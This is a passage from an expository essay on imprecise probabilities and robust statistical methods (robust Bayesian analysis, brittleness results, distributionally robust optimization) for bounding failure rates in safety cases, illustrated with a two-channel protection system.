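To support the third premise, Elga considers the candidate rules. Permissive rules make each bet optional, so they allow the person to refuse both. A strict rule might require the person to bet as if their credence were the midpoint, 45 per cent. They would then have to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, which is hard to justify when the evidence is too vague to support an exact credence. Other rules require someone who has refused Bet A to accept Bet B. But Bet B has the same consequences as if it had been offered alone, so Elga sees no reason why the earlier refusal should matter. Refusing a bet also provides no evidence about H, so it shouldn't change anyone's opinion about H.

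Some philosophers reject the first premise. According to Elga, Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, because they need not use the same distribution for each choice. Roberts (2013) argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credences are a case of vagueness.

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend gamma-maximin, the rule of maximising the lowest expected gain. A person who applies this rule to each bet in isolation refuses both, but a person who looks ahead and counts the bets they already hold accepts both. If they accept Bet A, they will accept Bet B too, because it turns a lowest expected gain of −$5 into a certain $5. If they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B and gain nothing, so they do better to accept Bet A. The rule does set exact prices, since this person would pay at most $10 for the $100 ticket.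 Elga can therefore repeat his complaint about the midpoint rule, but it has less force against a regulator who adopts the worst case as a policy of caution and need not claim that the evidence dictates it.

Imprecise probabilities also face an objection based on accuracy. We can score a credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.45 in H scores 0.3025 if H is true and 0.2025 if it is false. If we score the range from 0.1 to 0.8 by averaging the scores of its endpoints, it gets 0.425 and 0.325, which is worse either way. Other ways of scoring the range do not remove the difficulty. If the range gets one score when H is true and one when H is false, then either some precise credence does at least as well whether or not H is true, or the range beats some precise credence whether or not H is true. In the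 second case, that precise credence would be irrational even for someone who knew it to be the exact chance of H.

A defender of imprecise credences can refuse to reduce a range to one number. If H is true, the credences in the range score between 0.04 and 0.81, so the range as a whole is neither better nor worse than a single credence of 0.45. The drawback is that accuracy often cannot rank two states of belief. There is a more direct answer for safety bounds. If a system fails once in 1,000 demands, squared error penalises a stated probability of zero as much as one of two in 1,000, but only zero understates the danger. A safety bound is meant to avoid understatement, even if that makes it less accurate.

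Many people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In an example by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. People tend to prefer a bet on red to one on black, but they also tend to prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits these choices, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. Gamma-maximin fits both preferences. This is evidence about how people choose, and it doesn't settle whether they are right to choose that way.

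### Between one distribution and a set

The statistician Peter Grünwald takes a middle position in *Safe Probability* (2016). He allows people to use a single *pragmatic distribution* that is wrong in many respects, as long as they use it only for predictions for which it is safe. In the simplest case, an expected value is safe if every distribution in the credal set gives the same value. If engineers know only that each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, they can safely use the independence model to predict an average of two channel failures per 1,000 demands, because this holds however the failures are related. The model is therefore good enough for planning repairs, but it is not safe for predicting joint failures, because their rate depends on how the failures are related.

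The economists Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci separate doubt about which model is right from doubt about all of them. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020), they start with a set Q of models that a decision-maker takes seriously, and value an action f by

```
V(f) = min over all p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }
```

Here u(f) is the utility of the action's outcome, E_p is the expectation under the distribution p, and c(p, q) is a penalty for p's distance from the model q. The minimum over q accounts for doubt about which model in Q is right. The minimum over p also admits distributions outside Q, which are penalized more the further they are from the nearest model in Q. If the penalty is zero for every p in Q and infinite for every p outside it, the formula reduces to gamma-maximin over Q.

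Suppose Q contains the independence model and the difficult-demands model, and a joint failure causes a loss of one unit. A common penalty is λ times the relative entropy, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With λ = 0.2, V is about −0.0029, so the decision-maker treats the expected loss as 29 times what the difficult-demands model implies. Even if every model in Q is wrong, the expected loss under any p is at most 0.0029 plus the penalty for p. This is weaker than a safety bound because the limit grows as p moves away from Q. λ determines how fast it grows, and someone still has to justify the value chosen.

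### Private beliefs and public claims

Elga argues that each rational person has precise credences, but he allows that two rational people may have different credences given the same evidence. An engineer deciding what to believe can therefore average over the models with whatever weights seem right. But a safety case also has to persuade a regulator, the plant's operator and people living nearby, none of whom has to share the engineer's prior.

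Suppose the regulator's limit is one joint failure in 50,000 demands, or 20 per million. Three reviewers agree that either the independence model or the difficult-demands model is right, but they give the difficult-demands model weights of 1, 10 and 50 per cent. Their averages are 2, 11 and 51 failures per million, so two of them accept the plant and the third rejects it. They can all accept the worst-case bound of 100 per million, but that exceeds the regulator's limit, so the plant fails. If further evidence persuades all three that the difficult-demands model deserves a weight of at most 15 per cent, none of their averages can exceed 16 per million, and the plant passes. Robust Bayesian analysis extends this calculation to sets of priors.

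## What does robust Bayesian analysis guarantee?

The three reviewers disagreed only about the weight of one model, so agreeing on a maximum weight settled the matter. Usually the unknown is a failure rate, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and reviewers may disagree about the whole shape of the prior. In robust Bayesian analysis, statisticians update every prior in a class on the same data and report the range of answers. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) quotes his reason for wanting it, which is that nobody can ever specify a prior exactly, especially in a finite amount of time.

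The range is guaranteed to contain the answer that anyone with a prior in the class would get. If the failure rates of similar systems follow some distribution in the class, the range also contains the answer that this distribution would give. Both guarantees assume that the *likelihood* is right. This is the probability of the observed data given each possible failure rate, and it is the same for all the priors in the class.

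### Contaminated priors

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study the *ε-contamination class*, which contains every prior of the form

```
π = (1 − ε) π₀ + ε q
```

Here π₀ is the engineer's best guess at a prior, q is a contaminating distribution, and ε is the amount of error in π₀ that the engineer considers possible. If ε is 0.1, each prior in the class gives 90 per cent of the weight to π₀ and 10 per cent to q, which could be any distribution.

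To find the upper posterior probability of an event A, let Z be the average likelihood under π₀, and let p be the posterior probability of A that π₀ gives by itself. Let a and b be the contributions to the average likelihood under q from inside and outside A. Bayes' rule then gives

```
P(A | data) = [ (1 − ε) Z p + ε a ] / [ (1 − ε) Z + ε (a + b) ]
```

Contamination outside A only increases the denominator, so the worst q has b = 0. The fraction then grows with a, because adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction below one brings it closer to one. And a is largest if q puts all its mass on the most likely parameter inside A. If M is the likelihood there,

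```
upper P(A | data) = [ (1 − ε) Z p + ε M ] / [ (1 − ε) Z + ε M ]
```

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) gives this formula and the matching lower bound. The worst case is again at an extreme point of the set. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) explains that the class consists of all mixtures of priors whose contamination is concentrated on a single value.

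Suppose a protection system has met 5,000 demands without failing, and a regulator asks how likely it is that its failure rate θ exceeds one in 1,000. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability is 0.999⁵⁰⁰¹, or about 0.7 per cent. Now allow 10 per cent contamination. The likelihood of a clean record is (1 − θ)⁵⁰⁰⁰, which averages 1/5,001 under the uniform prior. Inside the event it is highest at its edge, where θ is one in 1,000 and the likelihood is 0.0067. The upper bound is therefore

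```
(0.9 × 0.0002 × 0.0067 + 0.1 × 0.0067) / (0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.0067)
   = 0.00067 / 0.00085
   = 0.79
```

The bound jumps from 0.7 to 79 per cent because the uniform prior gave the data a low probability. It spreads its weight over all failure rates, nearly all of which would have produced failures in 5,000 demands. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is 34 times as likely to complete those demands without failure as a system drawn from the uniform prior. The weight on the contamination therefore rises from 10 to 79 per cent. Even 1 per cent contamination gives a bound of 26 per cent.

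More testing reverses this, because a failure rate of one in 1,000 soon becomes hard to reconcile with the record:

| Demands without failure | Probability that θ > 1 in 1,000, uniform prior | Upper bound, 10% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 2 in a billion | about 5 in a million |

The bound is less alarming if the regulator asks for the probability of failure on the next demand. After 5,000 demands without a failure, this probability is about one in 5,000 under the uniform prior and at most one in 1,200 under any prior in the class. After updating, the worst prior has most of its weight on a failure rate of about one in 1,000. That rate is just high enough to count in full towards the first question, but it adds little to the probability of failure on the next demand.

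### Which priors to allow

A prior with a tenth of its weight on one exact value may seem implausible, so statisticians usually restrict the contaminations. In *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors with Unimodality Preserving Contaminations*, Sivaganesan (1993) allows only those that keep the whole prior *unimodal*, meaning that its density has a single peak. In one example, five electronic components have lasted 6,500 hours in total. With 10 per cent contamination, the posterior probability that the mean lifetime exceeds 800 hours is between 0.91 and 0.96. The range is wider if the data are surprising. In another example, a 95 per cent interval has a probability between 0.945 and 0.951 when the observation is near the prior's peak, but between 0.861 and 0.963 when it is further away.

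For the protection system, a similar restriction would be that the contamination's density never increases with the failure rate. The upper bound after 5,000 demands then falls from 79 per cent to 0.7 per cent, the same as for the uniform prior alone. This is because any such density is a mixture of uniform densities on intervals that start at zero, and none of these gives the event a higher posterior probability than the uniform prior does. The lower bound therefore depends almost entirely on an assumption about shape. An engineer who suspects a particular fault that would defeat the system on one demand in 1,000 has good reason to reject that assumption. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, instead starts from a few specific judgements about the prior and leaves its shape open.

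How one measures the error in a prior also matters. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Sprungk proves that the distance between two posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between the priors, where Z is the probability of the observed data under the prior. After 5,000 clean demands, Z is 1/5,001, so this bound guarantees that the posteriors differ by at most one percentage point only if the priors differ by at most about one in a million.

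The uniform prior gives failure rates below one in 1,000 a total weight of only 0.001, so another prior at a distance of 0.001 can give those rates no weight at all. Under that second prior, the failure rate is certain to exceed one in 1,000 demands, and no failure-free record can change that. A contaminated prior always keeps most of the original weight on low failure rates, so its bound eventually falls as failure-free demands accumulate.

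Sivaganesan (1996), in *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures*, reports that the range of posterior answers shrinks to zero as data accumulate for most of the classes statisticians have studied. If the contaminations have bounded densities, the gap between the worst posterior estimate and the best-fitting value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If the slopes of those densities are also bounded, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. These results describe the long run, and the table shows that 5,000 demands is still a small sample for a failure rate of one in 1,000.

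### Learning from ignorance

Someone who knows nothing about the failure rate might want to include every prior. This is the contamination class with ε = 1, for which the formula gives an upper bound of M/M = 1, and the lower bound is 0. The bounds stay there however many demands the system handles without failing, because the set includes priors that put all their probability on a single high failure rate and others that put it all on a single low one, and Bayes' rule doesn't change such priors. Statisticians call a set like this *vacuous*.

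Walley's *imprecise beta model* starts with equally wide bounds on the next demand but does learn. A beta distribution is a standard prior for an unknown rate. We can describe it by its expected failure rate t and a number s, which measures how many demands the prior is worth. After k failures in n demands, the expected failure rate is (k + st)/(n + s). The model fixes s and allows every t between 0 and 1, so the bounds on the probability of failure on the next demand are

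```
lower = k / (n + s)          upper = (k + s) / (n + s)
```

Before any data, the bounds are 0 and 1. With s = 2 and 5,000 failure-free demands, the upper bound is 2/5,002, or one in 2,501. If the system had failed three times in those demands, the bounds would be 3/5,002 and 5/5,002. The model can learn because no prior in the set has more weight than s demands, so data eventually outweigh all of them. After 5,000 failure-free demands, its upper bound on the probability that the failure rate exceeds one in 1,000 is 4 per cent, much lower than the contamination class gives.

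The evidence does not determine s. Walley suggested values of 1 or 2, but a more cautious engineer could choose 10. Using 10 instead of 2 would raise the number of clean demands needed for a bound of one in 1,000 from 1,998 to 9,990. The model also assumes perfect observation. If the test equipment misses one failure in 1,000, a system that fails on every demand has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ of producing a clean record over 5,000 demands. That probability is tiny but not zero, and the set includes priors so concentrated on such a system that even this evidence hardly changes them. The upper bound therefore stays at 1 however many clean demands are observed. Engineers can avoid this by excluding values of t close to 1, but they then have to justify the cut-off.

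Another option is to change how the set is updated. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, stress that imprecise probability has no single correct update rule. One could, for example, discard every prior that gave the observed data a probability below 5 per cent and apply Bayes' rule to the rest. Starting from the vacuous set, 5,000 clean demands would then lower the upper probability that θ exceeds one in 1,000 from 100 to 13 per cent. However, the guarantee would no longer cover anyone who holds one of the discarded priors. Bengio and colleagues similarly propose bounding the harm from AI agents by searching for theories that are dangerous but still plausible given the data.

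### Dilation

Data can also make the bounds wider. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) studies cases in which this happens whatever is observed. Suppose two coins each land heads half the time, but we know nothing about how their results are related. The probability r that both land heads could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

| What we know about the first coin | Probability that the second lands heads | Range |
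|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | exactly 1/2 |
| It landed heads | 2r | 0 to 1 |
| It landed tails | 1 − 2r | 0 to 1 |

Either result turns an exact probability into complete ignorance. The two-channel shutdown system behaves the same way if engineers know only that each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If they learn that channel A has failed, B's failure probability could be anything from 0 to 1. If they learn that A has worked, it could be anything from 0 to slightly over one in 1,000. In both cases, the engineers started with an exact figure for B and now have only a range.

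These bounds are all true, since they concern different probabilities. One in 1,000 is B's failure rate over all demands, while the range from 0 to 1 applies only to the demands on which A fails. A regulator who cares about all demands can keep using the first figure. Dilation is a bigger problem for someone who makes decisions as evidence arrives. A $0.40 ticket that pays $1 if the second coin lands heads has an expected gain of $0.10 before the first toss. After either result, its lowest expected gain is −$0.40. Someone who follows gamma-maximin would buy the ticket before the first toss, refuse it afterwards, and pay a little not to see the first coin. They can avoid this by deciding in advance to buy the ticket whatever the first coin shows, but they then have to ignore the updated bounds.

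### When the likelihood is wrong

Enlarging the set of priors does not help if every prior is combined with the same wrong likelihood. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) explains that when a model is misspecified, under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the parameter whose distribution is closest to the true one in relative entropy as data accumulate. Relative entropy is the average, over data from the true process, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability. Common outcomes dominate this average, so the closest model can be badly wrong about rare ones.

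In an example from Owhadi and colleagues, an analyst fits a normal distribution to data that are not normal. The posterior converges to the true mean and standard deviation, and the analyst uses the fitted model to predict how often a reading falls six or more standard deviations from the mean. The normal distribution gives about two in a billion. Other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation give up to 1/36, which is 14 million times as high. Owhadi and colleagues admit that anyone with a moderate amount of data would notice such an extreme case. But catastrophes occur in the tails, and a distribution that looks normal in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails is harder to detect.

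The two channels show the same problem. Suppose engineers record both channels together in the plant with difficult demands but analyse the data with the independence model. The likelihood splits into one factor for A's record and one for B's, so it doesn't depend on which failures happened together. With more data, the posterior concentrates on a joint failure rate of one in a million demands, even though the joint failure rate in the log is one in 10,000. Every prior that allows the channels' true individual failure rates leads to the same wrong answer, so the reported range shrinks around it and makes it look robust.

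Even a tiny prior weight on the right model can correct this, if someone thinks of that model. The relative entropy between the two models is only about 0.0004 per demand, but it accumulates with each demand. If the engineers give the difficult-demands model a prior weight of one in a million, it will be about as probable as the independence model after about 37,000 demands. By then they can expect three or four joint failures, whereas the independence model predicts 0.04. They could also discover the problem without a second model, by comparing the number of joint failures with the independence model's prediction. Owhadi and colleagues suggest that such checks, which lie outside strict Bayesian reasoning, may explain much of the practical success of Bayesian methods.

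### Brittleness

Owhadi and colleagues prove that a model that is nearly right can give answers that are completely wrong. Their first theorem concerns data on a continuous scale, such as temperature, measured to within some precision δ. The analyst has a model that gives a distribution for each parameter value, and a prior over those values. Each distribution can be replaced by any other within a distance α. The distance can be total variation or the Prokhorov metric, which also treats a slight shift of the outcomes as a small change.

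The theorem's main condition is that, as δ shrinks, the probability that the original model assigns to any interval of width δ shrinks to zero, uniformly over all intervals and parameter values. Most models for continuous data satisfy it. Then for every α, however small, there is a precision beyond which the posterior bounds on any quantity are at least as wide as the range of values possible under the prior. For example, if the prior allows failure probabilities from 0 to 1, the posterior bounds are 0 and 1. This holds for any number of observations, whatever their values.

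A small example shows the trick used in the proof. A quantity X lies between 0 and 1, and its average rises with a parameter θ. With a uniform prior on θ and a single reading of 0.5, the posterior estimate of the average is 0.5. We then alter the model for every θ below 0.999 by making readings in a tiny interval around 0.5 a billion times less likely. If the interval is narrow enough, no distribution changes by more than α. But the reading falls inside the interval, so it is now overwhelming evidence that θ is above 0.999, and the estimate of the average jumps to nearly 1. Making a similar change for all but the smallest values of θ instead would bring the estimate down to nearly 0.

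The second theorem assumes that the analyst can specify only finitely many features of the unknown distribution, such as the probabilities of various values for its first k moments (the averages of X, X² and so on). It has two conditions:

- For almost all values of these features, some distribution has those features but gives almost no probability to one of the observed readings.
- With positive probability, the features take values for which some distribution allows all the readings and brings the quantity of interest close to its maximum.

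The upper posterior bound is then the largest value that the quantity can take under any distribution the analyst allows. As before, the worst prior includes low-risk distributions under which the data have almost no probability, so almost all the posterior weight falls on the high-risk ones. In the main example of *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018), the quantity is the mean of a distribution between 0 and 1. However many moments the analyst specifies, the lower and upper posterior bounds approach 0 and 1 as the readings become more precise.

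How precise do they have to be? For one reading and a uniform prior over the possible moments, Owhadi and colleagues show that the upper bound on the mean is at least

```
1 − 4e (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))
```

With one moment, the formula puts the upper bound above 0.9 once δ falls to about one in a million. With three moments, δ has to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, far finer than any ordinary instrument can measure. Coarser readings might also push the upper bound above 0.9, since the formula gives only a lower limit on it, but the formula doesn't prove that they do.

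Owhadi and colleagues argue that worst priors in robust Bayesian analysis always depend on the data, in reply to the objection that theirs are built around the data, with a gap exactly where the reading fell. They also consider excluding such gaps by requiring every distribution to give the observed data roughly the same probability. In their example, the analyst knows only that X should average 3/8 and wants to bound the probability that X exceeds 3/4. Before any data, the upper bound is 1/2. If all distributions give the data exactly the same probability, the bound stays at 1/2 because the data provide no evidence for one distribution over another. If the probability of the data may differ from a reference value by a factor of two in either direction, the bound rises to 0.8 for very precise readings, and a factor of ten raises it to 0.99. Small tolerances on individual readings also compound,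 so with a tolerance of 1 per cent on each, 100 readings are enough to raise the bound to 0.88.

"On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference" concludes that learning and robustness conflict. Data can teach us something only if the models disagree about how probable the data were, but the same disagreement allows the worst prior to shift the posterior a long way. How severe the conflict is depends on how freely the models may differ. Few engineers, for example, would accept a model that gives a sensor almost no probability of producing readings right around the last one observed. The theorems show that a posterior can be untrustworthy even when the model is within 1 per cent of the truth in total variation.

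### Coarser data and other distances

Brittleness requires outcomes that are extremely improbable under the models. With finitely many outcomes, the condition of the first theorem fails, and Owhadi and colleagues accept that Bayesian inference is then robust. A record of successes and failures has only two outcomes per demand. If each failure rate in the model may be wrong by at most α, then after a long clean record the worst posterior estimate of the failure rate is about α. This bound is reassuring for a target failure rate of one in 100 but less so for one in a million, because the model must then be accurate to within one in a million. The earlier prior that was unaffected by clean records involved a different kind of change, which moved a little of the weight a long way.

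Sprungk traces brittleness to the choice of distance. Total variation limits how much two models differ over all possible data together. The observed data are a tiny part of these, so two close models can still give them probabilities that differ by an enormous factor. Sprungk proposes a distance that averages the difference between the likelihoods over the prior, then takes the largest value over all possible observations. If this distance is small compared with the probability density of the data, the posteriors are close too. But the analyst must then know that the model is accurate at every possible observation, which is a much stronger claim than overall accuracy.

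In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2019) propose a *coarsened posterior*. It assumes only that the model produced some data set close to the observed one, whereas a standard posterior assumes an exact match. If relative entropy measures closeness and the tolerance has an exponential distribution with mean 1/c, the result is approximately a *tempered posterior*, in which the likelihood is raised to the power c/(c + n). The n observations then count as only cn/(c + n) observations, which never exceeds c.

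Suppose c is 5,000 for the protection system. A record of 20,000 demands without failure then counts as only 4,000, and the posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds one in 1,000 is 1.8 per cent, compared with two in a billion for the standard posterior. Even with unlimited testing, this probability would not fall below 0.7 per cent. Discounting the data like this is a reasonable way to admit that a model is too crude to support extreme claims, although someone has to choose c.

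*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) finds that tempering, which raises the likelihood to a fixed power, makes hardly any difference to predictions once the sample is moderately large. The tempered posterior is wider but has nearly the same centre. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (Dewaskar, Tosh and colleagues) instead proposes reweighting the observations, within a total variation limit, so that they fit the model as well as possible. This protects estimates from outliers, but in a safety analysis the outliers may be the failures. A limit of 0.1 per cent is enough to remove every failure of a system that fails once in 1,000 demands.

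Coarsening does not correct the independence model's underestimate either. Setting c to match the model's actual error in the plant with difficult demands gives a value of about 2,700. With unlimited data and uniform priors, the expected probability that both channels fail is then about two in a million, still some 50 times too low. Coarsening widens the posterior for each channel's failure rate, but the model still multiplies the two rates. With distributionally robust optimization, engineers can instead build a set of distributions around the distribution of the data itself, including some in which the channels are dependent.

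## What does distributionally robust optimization guarantee?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for choosing a decision, such as the design of a plant, when the probability distribution behind it is uncertain. Engineers specify a credal set, which researchers in this field call an *ambiguity set*, and look for the decision with the lowest worst-case expected loss:

```
minimise over decisions x:   max over P in the set of  E_P[ loss(x, Z) ]
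```

Z stands for whatever is uncertain, such as the next demand on a shutdown system. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) uses the gamma-maximin rule, with losses in place of gains. If only failure matters, it selects the design with the lowest upper failure probability. In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) trace the principle to Walley and say that DRO differs in its focus on computation.

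The size of the set determines how cautious the method is. As Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, if the set contains a single distribution, the problem is ordinary optimization under risk. If it contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, the decision-maker has to guard against the worst outcome, however unlikely.

Researchers usually trace DRO to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock to order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Suppose a newspaper costs a shop 20p and sells for £1, unsold copies are worthless, and daily demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The order with the highest worst-case expected profit is 115 copies. In the worst case for this order, demand is 90 on four days out of five and 140 on the fifth, and the average profit is £72. Real demand rarely follows such a two-point distribution,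 and Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, cite evidence that decisions based on these distributions do poorly in likelier scenarios.

### Moments, divergences and distances

Scarf's set is a *moment set*, which contains every distribution whose averages satisfy certain constraints. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so the set stays large even if engineers know both values exactly. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this limitation led researchers to study balls around a nominal distribution, which is usually the distribution of the recorded data. Engineers can shrink a ball as they collect more data.

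A ball needs a measure of how far a distribution P is from the nominal distribution P₀. A *phi-divergence* compares the two outcome by outcome. It is the average, under P₀, of φ(s), where s is the ratio of an outcome's probability under P to its probability under P₀, and φ is a convex function that equals zero at s = 1. Three common choices are:

| Divergence | φ(s) |
|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ \|s − 1\| |
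| Relative entropy | s ln s − s + 1 |
| Chi-squared | (s − 1)² |

The *Wasserstein distance* instead measures the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of sand. Work here means the amount of sand moved multiplied by the distance it travels.

Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the difference with a photograph, a washed-out copy of it, and a version too dark to make out. They compare the images by the share of pixels at each of 256 grey levels. The relative entropy is 5.05 between the original and the washed-out copy, but only 2.33 between the dark version and the copy. Any relative-entropy ball around the copy that contains the original therefore also contains the dark version. The Wasserstein distances from the copy are 30.7 for the original and 84.0 for the dark version, which matches how similar the images look. Relative entropy compares each grey level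 only with itself, so it does not account for how similar neighbouring greys are.

### How duality makes the worst case computable

An ambiguity set usually contains infinitely many distributions, so nobody can check them one at a time. Duality replaces the search over distributions with a search over a few numbers.

Suppose the load on a crane averages 1 tonne, is never negative, and breaks the crane if it reaches 100 tonnes. For a load of z tonnes, z/100 is at least 1 whenever the crane breaks and at least 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.01 under every distribution in the set, so the probability that the crane breaks is at most 1 per cent. A load that is 100 tonnes 1 per cent of the time and zero otherwise reaches this bound.

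The same method works for any moment set. Engineers look for a constant plus a weighted sum of the constrained quantities, with only one weight per constraint, that is never below the loss. They choose the constant and weights that make the sum's highest expected value over the set as low as possible. As with the linear program for the two channels, any choice that keeps the sum from falling below the loss gives a sound bound. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the best choice gives the exact worst case under mild conditions. It is enough that the expected loss is never minus infinity and that the permitted averages form a closed, bounded, convex set that does not lie entirely on the edge of the set of possible averages.

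For relative entropy, the derivation starts from a formula by Donsker and Varadhan. For every bounded function f,

```
E_P[f] ≤ D(P, P₀) + ln E_P₀[ exp(f) ]
```

where D is the relative entropy. Now set f = loss/α for some positive number α, multiply both sides by α, and use the fact that D(P, P₀) is at most the radius r:

```
E_P[loss] ≤ α r + α ln E_P₀[ exp(loss/α) ]
```

The right-hand side does not depend on P, so it bounds the expected loss for every distribution in the ball. If the loss is bounded, the lowest value over all α is the exact worst case, so engineers only have to search over one number. The worst distribution multiplies each outcome's nominal probability by a factor proportional to exp(loss/α). The logarithmic term also appears in the penalised rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, but there someone has to choose the penalty λ, whereas here the radius determines α. An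 unbounded loss can make the expectation of exp(loss/α) infinite for every α, and then the bound is infinite.

Gao and Kleywegt prove a similar result for Wasserstein balls. In the simplest case,

```
worst case = min over λ ≥ 0 of
             { λ r + E_P₀[ max over z′ of ( loss(z′) − λ d(Z, z′) ) ] }
```

where d is the distance between outcomes. The outcomes have to form a complete, separable metric space, which covers nearly all practical cases. The loss has to be *upper semicontinuous*, meaning that its value at a point is never below the values it approaches nearby. A failure indicator satisfies this if the boundary of the failure region counts as failure. If the loss grows faster than the distance, as a squared loss does, the worst case can be infinite, because moving a tiny probability very far costs little and adds a great deal of loss.

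Suppose a pressure vessel fails at 20 bar. In 1,000 recorded cycles, the pressure peaked at 10 bar 990 times and at 18 bar 10 times. For each record, the inner maximum is 1 − λ times the distance to 20 bar, or zero if that is negative. If the radius is 0.05 bar, the best λ is 0.1 and the worst case is

```
0.1 × 0.05 + 0.01 × (1 − 0.1 × 2) = 0.013
```

The worst distribution raises all ten near misses by 2 bar, which uses 0.02 of the radius. The remaining 0.03 is enough to raise three ordinary cycles by 10 bar, so 13 cycles in 1,000 end in failure. Near misses therefore raise the bound, even though the vessel has never failed.

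### A one-in-a-million failure

Suppose the nominal failure probability p is one in a million, which is what the independence model gives for the joint failure of the two channels. With a radius of 0.01, the divergences give very different bounds:

- For total variation, the worst case is p + 0.01, or about 1 per cent.
- For relative entropy, the worst case is the probability q at which q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) reaches 0.01. This is about 0.16 per cent, and the best α is 0.136. An engineer who used α = 0.2 instead would get 0.20 per cent, which is looser but still sound.
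- For chi-squared, Kuhn and colleagues show that the expected loss can differ from its nominal value by at most the square root of the radius times the loss's nominal variance. The variance here is almost exactly p, so the worst case is p + √(0.01p), or about 0.01 per cent.

Engineers can also cap the density ratio s directly. If no outcome may be more than twice as likely as the nominal model implies, the worst case is two in a million. The last column shows what happens if the nominal model is a thousand times safer:

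| Limit on the set | Failures per million, nominal rate 1 in a million | Failures per million, nominal rate 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation ≤ 0.01 | 10,001 | 10,000 |
| Relative entropy ≤ 0.01 | 1,572 | 795 |
| Chi-squared ≤ 0.01 | 101 | 3.2 |
| Density ratio ≤ 2 | 2 | 0.002 |

We can imagine an adversary who picks any distribution within the limit. With a total variation radius of 0.01, the adversary can turn 1 per cent of all demands into failures, however rare failures were before, so the bound is never below 1 per cent. Relative entropy depends on the logarithm of the factor by which failures become more likely, so the adversary can still multiply a tiny probability by more than a thousand. Chi-squared depends on the square of that factor, so it restricts large multiples much more. With the cap, the adversary can at most double the nominal probability, so the bound is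 only as good as the nominal model.

The radii are in different units, so the table does not show which divergence is most cautious. A relative-entropy radius of 0.082 or a chi-squared radius of 100 would also give a bound of about 1 per cent. A bound is guaranteed only if the set contains the true distribution. The plant with difficult demands differs from the independence model by 0.0002 in total variation, 0.0004 in relative entropy and 0.0098 in chi-squared, so it is inside all three balls, and its 100 joint failures per million demands are within all three bounds. The capped set excludes this plant because joint failures are 100 times as likely as the nominal model implies, and that set's bound, the lowest in the table, is 50 times too low.

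### Failures that the nominal model rules out

If P₀ gives an outcome zero probability and P does not, the relative entropy between them is infinite. This is a serious problem if the nominal distribution comes from a record without failures. Suppose a system has handled 5,000 demands without failing, and engineers centre a relative-entropy ball on the distribution of outcomes in this record. Every distribution in the ball gives failure zero probability, so the upper failure probability is zero whatever the radius. A chi-squared ball has the same defect.

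Relative entropy is not symmetric, and reversing its arguments removes the problem. The ball then contains every distribution that makes the recorded data sufficiently likely, which is why Kuhn and colleagues call it a *likelihood* set. After n demands without a failure, a ball of radius r has an upper failure probability of 1 − exp(−r). Setting r to ln(20)/n gives about 3/n, the same 95 per cent bound that engineers get by counting failure-free demands. For 5,000 demands, the bound is about one in 1,670.

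A Wasserstein ball of any positive radius also includes distributions that give some probability to failures nobody has observed, provided those failures are a finite distance from an observed outcome. For the two channels, the distance between two outcomes could be the number of channels that behave differently. If neither channel has ever failed, a ball of radius 0.001 then includes distributions in which both fail together as often as once in 2,000 demands.

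Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, use such sets for networks whose components rarely fail. In a small example, they choose the capacities of links that pass through three unreliable nodes. Optimising against the recorded data alone required at least 1,000 samples to come within 5 per cent of the best solution. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.001 did much better on sparse data, but a total variation ball did no better than the data alone. Total variation treats all unobserved outcomes as equally distant, so the worst case puts all the spare probability on every node failing at once. A safety case that uses a Wasserstein ball therefore has to justify the distance as well as the radius, because the distance determines which unobserved failures are treated as close to the observed outcomes.

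### What a sample can guarantee

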